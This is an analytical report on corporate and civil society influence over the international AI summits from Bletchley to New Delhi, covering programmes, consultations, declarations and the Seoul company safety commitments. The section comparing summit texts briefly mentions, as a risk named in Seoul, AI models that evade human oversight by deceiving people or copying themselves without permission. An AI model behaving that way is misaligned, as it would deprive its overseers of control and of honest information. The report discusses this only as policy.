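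Nelson also praised the summit. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), a transcript of a panel on 20 February, quotes her as saying that it was the first AI conference she had attended that included the community "in any considerable way". She called this revolutionary. Her two remarks are compatible, since the public could join much of the week but not the part attended by the most powerful people.

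The panel shows how hard it is to judge a session by its place on the programme. It was organised by the AI Now Institute and the Aapti Institute, two research groups concerned with the politics of AI. Alanoca and Okolo complain that it was the summit's only women-only panel and that the summit's organisers put it in the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Yet it had influential speakers, including Anne Bouverot, the French president's AI envoy, and Ravneet Kaur, the head of India's competition regulator.

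### Paris and the discussion of risk

People with quite different worries about AI criticised the Paris summit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reviewed the programme as leaders were travelling to the summit. It found that industry speakers "notably outnumber" civil society leaders, and that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability (EFF, 2025). EFF didn't give a count of speakers or explain how it classified academics, so readers can't tell how large the imbalance was. The claim about panels is easier to test, because a single panel on either subject would refute it. EFF acknowledged that human rights concerns came up in a few sessions.

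Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, objected mainly to its treatment of severe risks. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, he wrote that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on new security threats in hotels around the city. Discussion took place in "a back room" of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The opening address encouraged delegates to dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that present harms also got little attention.

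His account is that of one participant, who had wanted the series to keep Bletchley's focus on severe risks. EFF did not share that preference, so its agreement with him on present harms makes that part of the criticism more convincing.

The hotel meetings also cast some doubt on the idea that companies had taken over. According to RUSI, the subjects discussed offsite included companies' own safety frameworks, which set out how a company plans to keep its models safe and secure. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered presenting these frameworks one of the original purposes of the summit series. Some company staff therefore lost their place on the main programme along with independent researchers. The simplest explanation is that the French government wanted to talk about investment, which also suited companies looking for customers and data centres. Around the time of the summit, President Macron announced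 €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

A year later, the safety report was also discussed away from the main venue, at an event Nolan describes at the Canadian Embassy in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, spoke by video link because he was stuck in traffic, but he attended a dinner with Modi that evening. A count of sessions doesn't include such access, which may be worth more than a place on a panel.

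Other observers of the Paris summit thought the criticism was overstated. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) collected the views of three people from civil society. Nicolás Grossman, who works on an index of responsible AI, said that several important side events might soften the impression that ethics and human rights had lost priority. Laura Kupe, a consultant, saw efforts "at the highest levels" to include the Global Majority (the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Faisal Lalani, a research fellow, agreed that the summit had included those countries in the discussions.

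This answers only part of the criticism. A summit can invite more countries and still give companies most of the speaking time, and EFF's criticism was about the main programme, not the side events. Kupe had also helped run an official side event, so she had a reason to view them favourably. Grossman was less favourable about the summit overall than about its side events, because he thought it had missed its chance to address the global inequalities that AI is making worse.

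Konstantinos Komaitis also complained in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil society organisations had great difficulty getting a ticket, and that governments didn't deal directly with other participants on the first day, then met behind closed doors on the second. If he is right, a better balance of speakers on the first day would have made little difference, because the people negotiating would not have heard them.

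### Side events

Alanoca and Okolo argue that as the official summits have narrowed their focus, side events have become a more formal venue for people working on AI ethics and safety. The largest civil society gathering around the New Delhi summit was the Global Network Initiative's forum on 16 February, which brought together close to 300 academics, campaigners and funders, but no governments or companies. The next day's conference was open to everyone and drew over 400 people from more than 55 countries.

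Of the 360 people in the organisers' breakdown of that conference, 144 (40%) came from civil society, 55 (15%) from foundations, 46 (13%) from governments, 37 (10%) from companies and 36 (10%) from academia. Few other breakdowns for events around the summits give actual numbers, and this one shows how different the side events could be from the main stage. Academics were still a small group, so more room for civil society doesn't necessarily mean more room for researchers.

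The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, where researchers and campaigners discuss how the public can take part in decisions about AI, began alongside the Paris summit and returned in New Delhi. Ganesh attended in New Delhi and wished it weren't a fringe event, because she thought many people at the main venue would have been interested. She also saw some value in ignoring the hype.

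Separate events can keep groups from talking to each other. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) quotes Priya Vora, head of the Digital Impact Alliance, saying that the New Delhi summit had "reinforced some of those silos". Many delegates told the reporter that some of the best conversations happened at private dinners in nearby hotels, where people from technology, development and civil society had less chance to mix.

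In the Deccan Herald, Tennison argues that the Bletchley summit came closer than any other in the series to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics, though she did not much like it at the time and still calls it exclusive. The few civil society groups inside sat at roundtables with ministers and the leaders of the largest companies, and she believes their influence is visible in the official summary of the discussions. By her account, those few seats gave civil society more influence than several hundred at a conference across town.

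### AI for Good and the Birhane dispute

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already holds a large AI summit in Geneva every year, called AI for Good. It is separate from the series that began at Bletchley, but it is a useful comparison because one of its speakers published a count.

Abeba Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, used the event's website to classify the main-stage speakers at the 2025 summit by affiliation. Of 82 speakers, 37 (45%) came from industry, 5 from academia and 3 from civil society. Many of the other 37 presumably worked for governments or UN bodies, so companies had by far the largest share of the non-governmental speakers. Alanoca and Okolo later wrote that almost half of the summit's speakers came from tech companies. That is slightly too broad, because Birhane counted only main-stage speakers and included all of industry.

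Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, published the count while criticising the organisers for how they had treated her. That is a reason to check her figures against the ITU's own list, *AI for Good Global Summit 2025 Speakers*.

The dispute was about her keynote on 8 July 2025. She says she had sent the organisers an abstract more than a month earlier and her slides a week earlier. Two hours before the talk, they told her to either remove the material they objected to or have an informal conversation on stage without slides. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". In an interview with Goudarzi (2025), *AI for good, with caveats*, she said she had also removed a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data.

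She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide wouldn't single out those five. When she declined, they told her to withdraw, but they changed their minds about ten minutes later and she gave the talk with the slide included.

According to Coda Story, the ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. The details come from Birhane, but the agency did not deny demanding cuts, so there is little reason to doubt that it did.

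The organisers' motives are less clear. Birhane believes they were protecting the technology industry, and their objection to the logos supports her view. The cuts about Israel and Gaza could equally have come from a UN agency's fear of a diplomatic row. She doesn't say that any company asked for the changes.

The transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) shows that she still named Microsoft and Google and accused them of working with governments that enable war crimes. She also called being allowed to speak about this on the main stage "a good start". The podcast Computer Says Maybe reports that she later gave the full talk at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival.

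In her own count, Birhane is one of five academics. That category does not show how critical her talk was, or that she spent an hour negotiating over it. Labels are just as poor a guide to what company speakers said. Karen Hao, a journalist on the AI Now and Aapti panel in New Delhi, said that companies there had adopted the language of inclusion and empowering marginalised communities to sell their technology. A keyword search would have counted those speeches as evidence of a balanced programme.

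Studying what people said would be the best way to settle this. Digital Watch has published transcripts from both AI for Good and New Delhi, so researchers could compare how much time company and independent speakers spent on particular risks or on regulation. They would first need to correct transcription errors, such as "Lion" for LAION, a well-known collection of images and captions, in Birhane's talk. They would also need to publish their coding rules, which neither Gupta nor EFF did.

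## Whether consultations and working groups changed the outcome

Officials have usually written most of the statement before a summit opens. Consultations and working groups begin months earlier, when outsiders have a better chance of influencing what the host proposes. France used both before the Paris summit, and enough of the record is public to compare people's requests with the outcome.

### What citizens and experts asked for

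Between September and December 2024, five organisations ran two consultations in partnership with the French presidency. The organisations were Make.org, which runs online consultations; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; CNNum, France's digital advisory council; and research centres at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure, whose board Bouverot chairs.

In the first consultation, anyone could go online to propose ways of making AI serve the public good and vote on other people's proposals. The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), lists 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, 502 of which the organisers validated. The results page of the same name lists the same numbers of participants and votes but 649 proposals. The organisers don't explain the difference.

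They treated a proposal as popular if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if support was lower and more than 15% of votes were against. After setting aside borderline cases, they grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones. The most popular idea, with 86% support, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. Harmonising ethics and global governance got 85%, and strengthening the law got 81%. It is hard to tell whether ideas this broad changed a summit's outcome, because the organisers of almost any summit could claim to have acted on them.

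One proposal to stop using AI had 49% in favour and 39% against, which made it controversial under the organisers' rules. A proposal to train people to use AI at work, submitted under the name "Axa", was also classed as controversial. The insurer AXA was among the consultation's supporters, but this doesn't seem to have helped it with voters.

The voters were not a random sample. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but made up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and made up 29%. The organisers compared voters with the population of France, using figures from the French statistics office, even though the invitation was international. Correcting for age would not solve the main problem, which is that people who spend an evening voting on AI policy probably care about it more than other people do. By contrast, Democracy Without Borders describes a coalition that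 planned to bring together 10,000 people from over 100 countries, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender and education.

For the second consultation, The Future Society gathered the views of over 200 specialists from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. They were self-selected too, but their requests were much more specific. The organisers listed ten proposed deliverables, two under each of five priorities: global governance, safety standards, education, the environment and AI in the public interest.

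The organisers presented both sets of results on 9 December 2024 at a conference in Paris. In their announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, Bouverot thanked the participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action". She didn't commit France to any particular proposal.

### The five working groups

The working groups, or contact groups, were closer to the official preparations. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes one group for each of the summit's five themes, each under an envoy appointed by France. A steering committee of some 40 countries and international institutions, with representatives of universities, companies and civil society, met five times to give the groups general direction. The groups were responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes".

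Over 700 people took part according to the press kit, and over 800 according to another official count. The group on trust in AI included more than 20 governments, about 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The group on the future of work had almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers. More than 200 people joined the public-interest group, which had met three times by the time of the press kit. A group that large can react to a plan in three meetings, but few of its members can help write one.

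Civil society was therefore well represented on paper. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy site the month before the summit, expected a third of the participants in Paris to come from civil society. It also urged future hosts to tell civil society groups how their contributions had shaped the agenda. France does not appear to have published such an account, so any influence can only be looked for by comparing the proposals with the results.

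### What became of the proposals

The table compares nine of the experts' proposals with the final statement and the initiatives that governments and their partners launched in Paris.

| Proposal | What Paris produced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI Commons" of shared resources | A public-interest AI platform, launched as Current AI | Mostly adopted |
| A "GreenAI Leaderboard" tracking how sustainable models are | The AI Energy Score Leaderboard | Adopted |
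| Mandatory, auditable efficiency standards for models | A voluntary coalition on sustainable AI | Diluted |
| An international task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories to study AI and work | Diluted |
| New ways to include civil society and poorer countries | A sentence recognising the need for inclusive dialogue | Diluted |
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | Renewed support for a UN panel already planned | Adopted in part |
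| A report card on companies' commitments | A sentence noting the earlier commitments | Dropped |
| Clear thresholds for AI oversight | Discussion at the summit, nothing in the statement | Dropped |
| A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking | A mention of education as a subject for the job observatories | Dropped |

The AI Commons has the strongest claim to success. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that Current AI began with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce. Its planned work on open data, models and auditing is close to what the experts wanted. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* also describes the AI Commons as giving citizens around the world a say in how AI develops, but the signatories in Paris described the new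 platform in terms of data, computing power, talent and money, and did not mention a role for citizens.

It is also doubtful that the consultation led to the platform. The working group on public-interest AI had been meeting since June 2024, three months before the consultation opened. The experts may have endorsed something the French team already intended to do, and the endorsement may have helped raise money for it. Or the same people may have made the same argument in both the working group and the consultation.

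The experts got a ranking on the environment, but no requirement. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, that would pursue dialogue and joint projects. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, was unimpressed, and said in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that it had instead joined a "very different" coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations.

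The statement's signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. In *Leaked*, a Transformer news article from the week before the summit, Nick Moës, director of The Future Society, called the observatory an "important step forward" and said it aligned with recommendations from the consultation. Moës was well placed to know what people had asked for, but he did not say that the consultation led to the observatory.

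A match between what experts recommended and what a summit declared can be misleading. The Paris signatories would probably have backed a scientific panel on AI even without a consultation. They did so two months after the experts asked for one in December 2024, but UN members had already agreed on an independent scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Paris signatories cited that agreement as their source.

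Education did surprisingly badly, given that both consultations supported it. The citizens' popular ideas included training people to use AI ethically and recognise its biases. The observatories partly addressed concerns about jobs, since governments can't respond to job losses they haven't measured, but the experts had asked for a task force on the disruption itself.

Two of the dropped proposals would have put the most direct pressure on AI companies. According to the French press kit, the summit was going to take stock of the safety commitments companies had already made, but the signatories merely noted them. The statement left out thresholds, which are levels of risk at which developers or governments must act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, another commentary on the OECD site, reports that participants in Paris discussed how to set them and wanted governments, developers, researchers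 and the public to be involved.

Proposals to build or measure something therefore did better than proposals to restrict or grade companies. Company lobbying could explain this, but so could the limits on a summit host, who can announce a fund or an observatory on the day but can't impose a mandatory standard on developers in other countries. The second explanation fits the efficiency standards but not the report card, which needed no legal power, only governments willing to publish an unflattering comparison.

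The Future Society, the organisation behind the expert consultation, made modest claims afterwards. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), which it published with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, said the summit had "partly addressed" the gaps in AI governance, citing Current AI, the job observatories and the energy leaderboard. It also warned that enforceable mechanisms were still missing. Since The Future Society had good reason to advertise its successes, this is probably close to the most that anyone could claim for the consultation.

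### The leaked draft

Transformer published the full text of a draft statement dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris AI Summit opened. After the summit, its article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final version "identical to the leaked draft".

The official text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same wording as the published draft, except that it fills in the number of countries taking part and adds three footnotes. The footnotes restrict the statement to civilian uses of AI, name the nine countries that founded the public-interest platform, and link the promised dialogues to an older UN process on the information society. The official text also repeats the draft's misprint "though the creation of network of Observatories" in the passage on learning about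 AI and jobs.

The statement's text was therefore settled before anyone spoke at the summit on 10 February, and the speeches, panels and dinners in Paris had no visible effect on it. After the draft leaked, several experts publicly criticised how little it contained on AI risk, but this had no visible effect either. Governments could still decide whether to sign, and the United States and Britain refused, but nobody reopened the text to win them over.

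The official list of signatories includes eight organisations that are neither governments nor international bodies, among them the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Only governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The eight organisations' signatures show that they accepted the text, but they may not have helped write it.

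Any influence on the wording must have come before 30 January, either through the working groups, which had been meeting since the summer, or in the seven weeks after the organisers presented the consultation results. A draft from November would show whether officials added or removed anything in response to the consultations, but none seems to be public.

Companies may not have needed the summit's statement. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, attended the summit as delegates. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they argued that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race "outside the Summit, in closed door conversations". If they are right, most of what companies achieved that week would not show up in the summit's statement.

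### New Delhi and multilingual AI

Each of India's seven working groups prepared one of the summit's chosen subjects. The government also set up expert engagement groups, through which outside specialists could contribute.

The Indian working groups left more documents than the French ones. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the Indian government's list of results, includes the summit declaration, guiding principles on teaching people new skills, a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI and a framework for a "Trusted AI Commons". The titles closely match the groups' subjects, which suggests that the groups' work contributed to the documents. They don't show which members wrote the documents, or whether a ministry had outlined the contents beforehand.

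The best example of outside influence comes from the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The Global Network Initiative says both organizations contributed to two of the expert engagement groups and helped shape outcomes there, including voluntary commitments by companies on AI that works well in more languages.

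The claim is plausible because it identifies both the route and the result, which most accounts of influence don't, and because the two organisations had spent almost a year in talks with Indian officials. But it is their own account, and it doesn't specify what they asked for or which words changed. Minutes of the meetings or successive drafts could confirm it.

The commitment on multilingual AI was also easy for companies to accept, because a firm that improves its Hindi or Swahili model can sell it to more people. The Indian government wanted it too. The evidence that expert groups give outsiders real power would be much stronger if a rights group persuaded companies to accept independent audits they did not want.

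### The participation paradox

A month after the New Delhi summit, four people from the two organisations reviewed the summit series in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). They describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from choosing subjects and making decisions.

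They blame the way governments organise the summits. Officials negotiate while researchers and campaigners hold separate discussions, and there is no established procedure for passing conclusions from those discussions to the negotiators. In Paris, they write, the working groups had "variable impact". In New Delhi, the government included civil society, but only on terms it set alone. Because the rules change with each host, organisations often learn how to contribute only at the last minute, which favours those with spare staff.

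Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* makes a similar complaint, asking for civil society to be included when governments negotiate and draft the official outcomes. Technology companies founded Partnership on AI, and it was one of the eight outside signatories in Paris, so even a well-connected organisation thought panels and signatures weren't enough.

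In *Civil Society*, Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), who both had roles at institutions that helped run the Paris consultations, draw a comparison with the Third Estate in 1789. They write that it represented at least 97% of the French population but had only one vote out of three, so the clergy and nobility could outvote it. The comparison works well for procedure, since large numbers of participants count for little if they have no part in the decision. It is weaker on representation, because campaign groups, professors and the 11,661 people who joined an online consultation don't represent 97% of any population.

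The Global Network Initiative claims that it helped shape a commitment and that civil society remains largely shut out. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true. An organisation with corporate members, an Indian university partner and a year of official contacts may influence one voluntary commitment while most of the 300 people at its own forum have no influence.

Outsiders could comment on the next summit before the host had settled its plans. In the first half of 2026, Swiss officials told an online session with more than 65 participants that the format, date and scope of the Geneva summit were still open, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Researchers could still have asked for a different subject on the agenda, but this became harder on 12 August, when the Federal Council announced the theme and priorities.

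## What declarations and company commitments show about influence

Governments have endorsed at least one text at every AI summit, and the wording has changed a great deal since 2023. These texts are an obvious place to check whether companies have steered the summits away from the dangers of their own products.

### The texts side by side

The Bletchley wording below comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts from Seoul. Leaders agreed a declaration and a statement on safety science, and ministers agreed a longer statement the next day. The Paris wording comes from the AI Action Summit statement. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration with a list of endorsers.

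| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None named | None named |
| Present harms | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | "the full spectrum of AI risks", with privacy and energy use named | Jobs, energy use, false information, market concentration | Energy and resource use |
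| Human rights | Governments should protect them | Governments should protect and promote them | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Access and development | Help for developing countries to build capacity | One of three priorities, as "inclusivity" | Top of the list of priorities | The main subject |
| Duties on companies | "particularly strong responsibility" for safety at the frontier | "particular responsibility", plus separate company promises | Signatories "note" the earlier promises | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
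| Follow-up | A research network and another summit in 2024 | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris | A UN dialogue and scientific panel | "continued cooperation", with no date |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries at the time | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

The most specific language on severe risks came from Seoul, after the organisers had already taken "Safety" out of the summit's name. At Bletchley, governments warned of catastrophe but were vague about how it might happen. Six months later, ministers in Seoul described a model that could give real help to a group making chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Paris statement uses the word "risks" once, in a promise about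 the reliability of information. The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "human rights". Its endorsers came closest when they agreed that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects".

The unions and rights groups that wrote to Sunak in 2023 thought attention to distant risks came at the expense of present harms. By the New Delhi summit, however, both distant risks and present harms had largely disappeared from the summit texts. The Bletchley signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important". None of the Seoul texts mentions bias, fairness or discrimination. The Paris signatories took up jobs, energy use, consumer protection and market concentration, though a dominant AI company is unlikely to have asked for the last of these. In New Delhi, governments mentioned AI's growing demand for energy and natural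 resources, but not privacy, bias, surveillance or job losses.

The critics of Bletchley were still partly right, because the declaration's signatories named the everyday problems in one paragraph and then set out a programme of work on frontier risks only.

The wording on companies softened too. Governments at Bletchley expected frontier developers to test their systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans for controlling dangerous capabilities. By New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of industry-led measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in that short declaration, applied to nearly everything the summit produced. This change fits company interests best, although a host who wants 90 governments to sign also has good reason to promise them that nothing is compulsory.

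### Who signed and who refused

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but none of the Seoul texts. It signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy. The United States and Britain signed in Seoul but refused to in Paris, where The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries. All three endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Officials announced 88 endorsers when the summit closed, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's website now lists 92.

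The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, had 29 original endorsers, counting the European Union. All but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the 2026 New Delhi text, which does not contain the word "risk".

These governments hadn't necessarily changed their minds. A government can accept an omission more easily than a sentence it dislikes, and the United States, China, Russia and Iran were unlikely to agree on much that was contentious. That may be why the mention of human rights was dropped, though China had accepted human rights language at Bletchley and in Paris, so the cut wasn't needed just to get China to sign.

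### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most detailed safety promises at any of the summits. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 firms had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

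Under the commitments, each company sets a risk threshold, defined by what a model can do, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, or by the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. It then tests its models against the threshold before release and, "as appropriate", during training. It also describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold and explains what it will do if a model reaches it. If no safeguard is good enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

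Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The wording gives companies wide discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. They may later change their approach if they publicly explain why. A stricter condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

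The idea also came from companies. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as inspired by these three policies. The summit therefore asked the leading developers' competitors to adopt a practice those developers had designed for themselves. This influence put severe risks at the centre of the text and left companies to define them, and it could not be detected by counting guests or looking for missing words.

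### How far they complied

Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared these frameworks that month in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two signatories, IBM summarised its existing rules without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. On a strict count, which excludes IBM and Samsung, 12 of the 20 signatories kept the promise, or 10 of the original 16.

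The companies that missed the deadline were slow to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that still had no published framework that November, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, graded nine companies, including seven Seoul signatories. Two of those seven, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral, still had no published framework. Mistral's case is awkward for France because the deadline was the summit in Paris, where Mistral is based. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework from developers of the riskiest models.

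Governments did worse at keeping their own promise. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The UK government presented this as the first agreement of its kind in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and its signatories didn't mention the plan to develop them.

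Publishing a framework is also an easy test to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

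Those marks look terrible, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies could score badly and still have done what they promised in Seoul. It is harder to excuse that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. An outsider can't check whether a company has crossed such a threshold, even though the Seoul signatories had agreed that someone should be able to.

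The promise to stop has weakened further. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In the week after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). The company's own plans for reducing risk are now "public goals" instead of "hard commitments".

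Part of Anthropic's explanation is that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. Governments that rely on company thresholds have a serious problem if a company with full access to its own model can't tell whether it has crossed one.

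Anthropic also argued that some of the strongest safeguards would be impossible without government help, and that politics had turned against regulation. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which is a reason to treat its grades with care. But readers can check this finding by comparing successive versions of the companies' policies.

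Whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments is arguable. Companies reserved the right to change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, so it may now be more transparent than before. But a promise not to build a model under certain conditions loses most of its value if the company can withdraw it when a competitor gets close.

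Laws have partly replaced voluntary commitments. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frameworks from frontier developers. In California, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues add that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation. Because companies still write their own frameworks, the threat of a fine gives them a reason to promise less.

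### Does a larger company presence weaken the agenda on risk?

Companies made up 67% of the non-governmental guests at Seoul, compared with 47% at Bletchley, yet Seoul produced both the most specific government language on severe risks and the most specific company promises. This contradicts a simple version of the capture argument, in which a summit does less about risk the more companies its host invites. It is the only comparison available, because no other summit has published a guest list that could be used to test the claim.

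The British and Korean governments wanted companies to sign commitments, so they had to invite the firms that would sign them. The ambition on safety may therefore have caused the high company share, which doesn't show that inviting companies makes a summit tougher. The best-known signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were also promising to do what they already did, while their competitors had to catch up.

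It was already unclear whether companies would keep the promises they made at Bletchley. By late April 2024, three of the four large developers that had agreed there to testing before release had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The New Delhi summit was the most open in the series but produced the weakest text on risk, which counts against the opposite theory, that more open summits produce a stronger agenda on harm. But the visitors had no chance to change that text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a note that officials in Brussels circulated on 13 February, three days before the summit opened, already contains the declaration. The final version differs only in small corrections and the addition of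 the endorsers' names.

Company influence on a summit declaration depends on who saw the drafts one to three months before the summit, so guest lists measure company presence too late.

A more careful version of the capture argument is that companies don't mind a summit about severe risks as long as the remedies stay voluntary. The declarations and commitments are consistent with this, but they would look much the same without company influence, because summits can't make binding rules and most governments are reluctant to give them that power.

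### Other explanations for the shift

The hosts' economic aims explain a good deal of the summits' agendas. Stieffatre reported in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the Paris summit to launch a €200 billion AI initiative, alongside Macron's €109 billion of investment. In a later note to other EU governments, France called the summit a diplomatic success "but also an economic one, thanks to its Business Day" (Council of the EU, *AI and follow-up of the AI Action Summit*, 2025). Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the declaration alongside a "$200 billion boost".

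Economic ambition is hard to separate from company influence. A government courting investors may avoid wording they would dislike without being asked. But Britain and South Korea also wanted investment. The Bletchley signatories had called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and ministers in Seoul gave innovation its own section in their statement. Economic ambition alone doesn't explain why severe risks appeared in those texts but not in the later ones.

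The change of administration in Washington came too late to explain the theme of the Paris summit. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before it opened. The French organiser had been promising a broader "Action" summit since July 2024, and EU officials were discussing a draft statement on 14 January. The new administration could better explain why the United States refused to endorse the Paris statement, which had passages on human rights, gender equality and global governance, but then endorsed a New Delhi declaration that doesn't mention human rights or gender equality and makes almost everything voluntary. The Indian hosts may have trimmed the text to win US support, but the same cuts would also have made it more acceptable to several other governments.

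Competition between states pushed in the same direction. In Paris, von der Leyen said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", and a government that believes this has little reason to accept limits its rivals might ignore. Anthropic used much the same reasoning to justify its change of policy a year later. But the United States and China were already intense rivals in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Competition explains which countries sign a declaration better than it explains what the hosts put in it.

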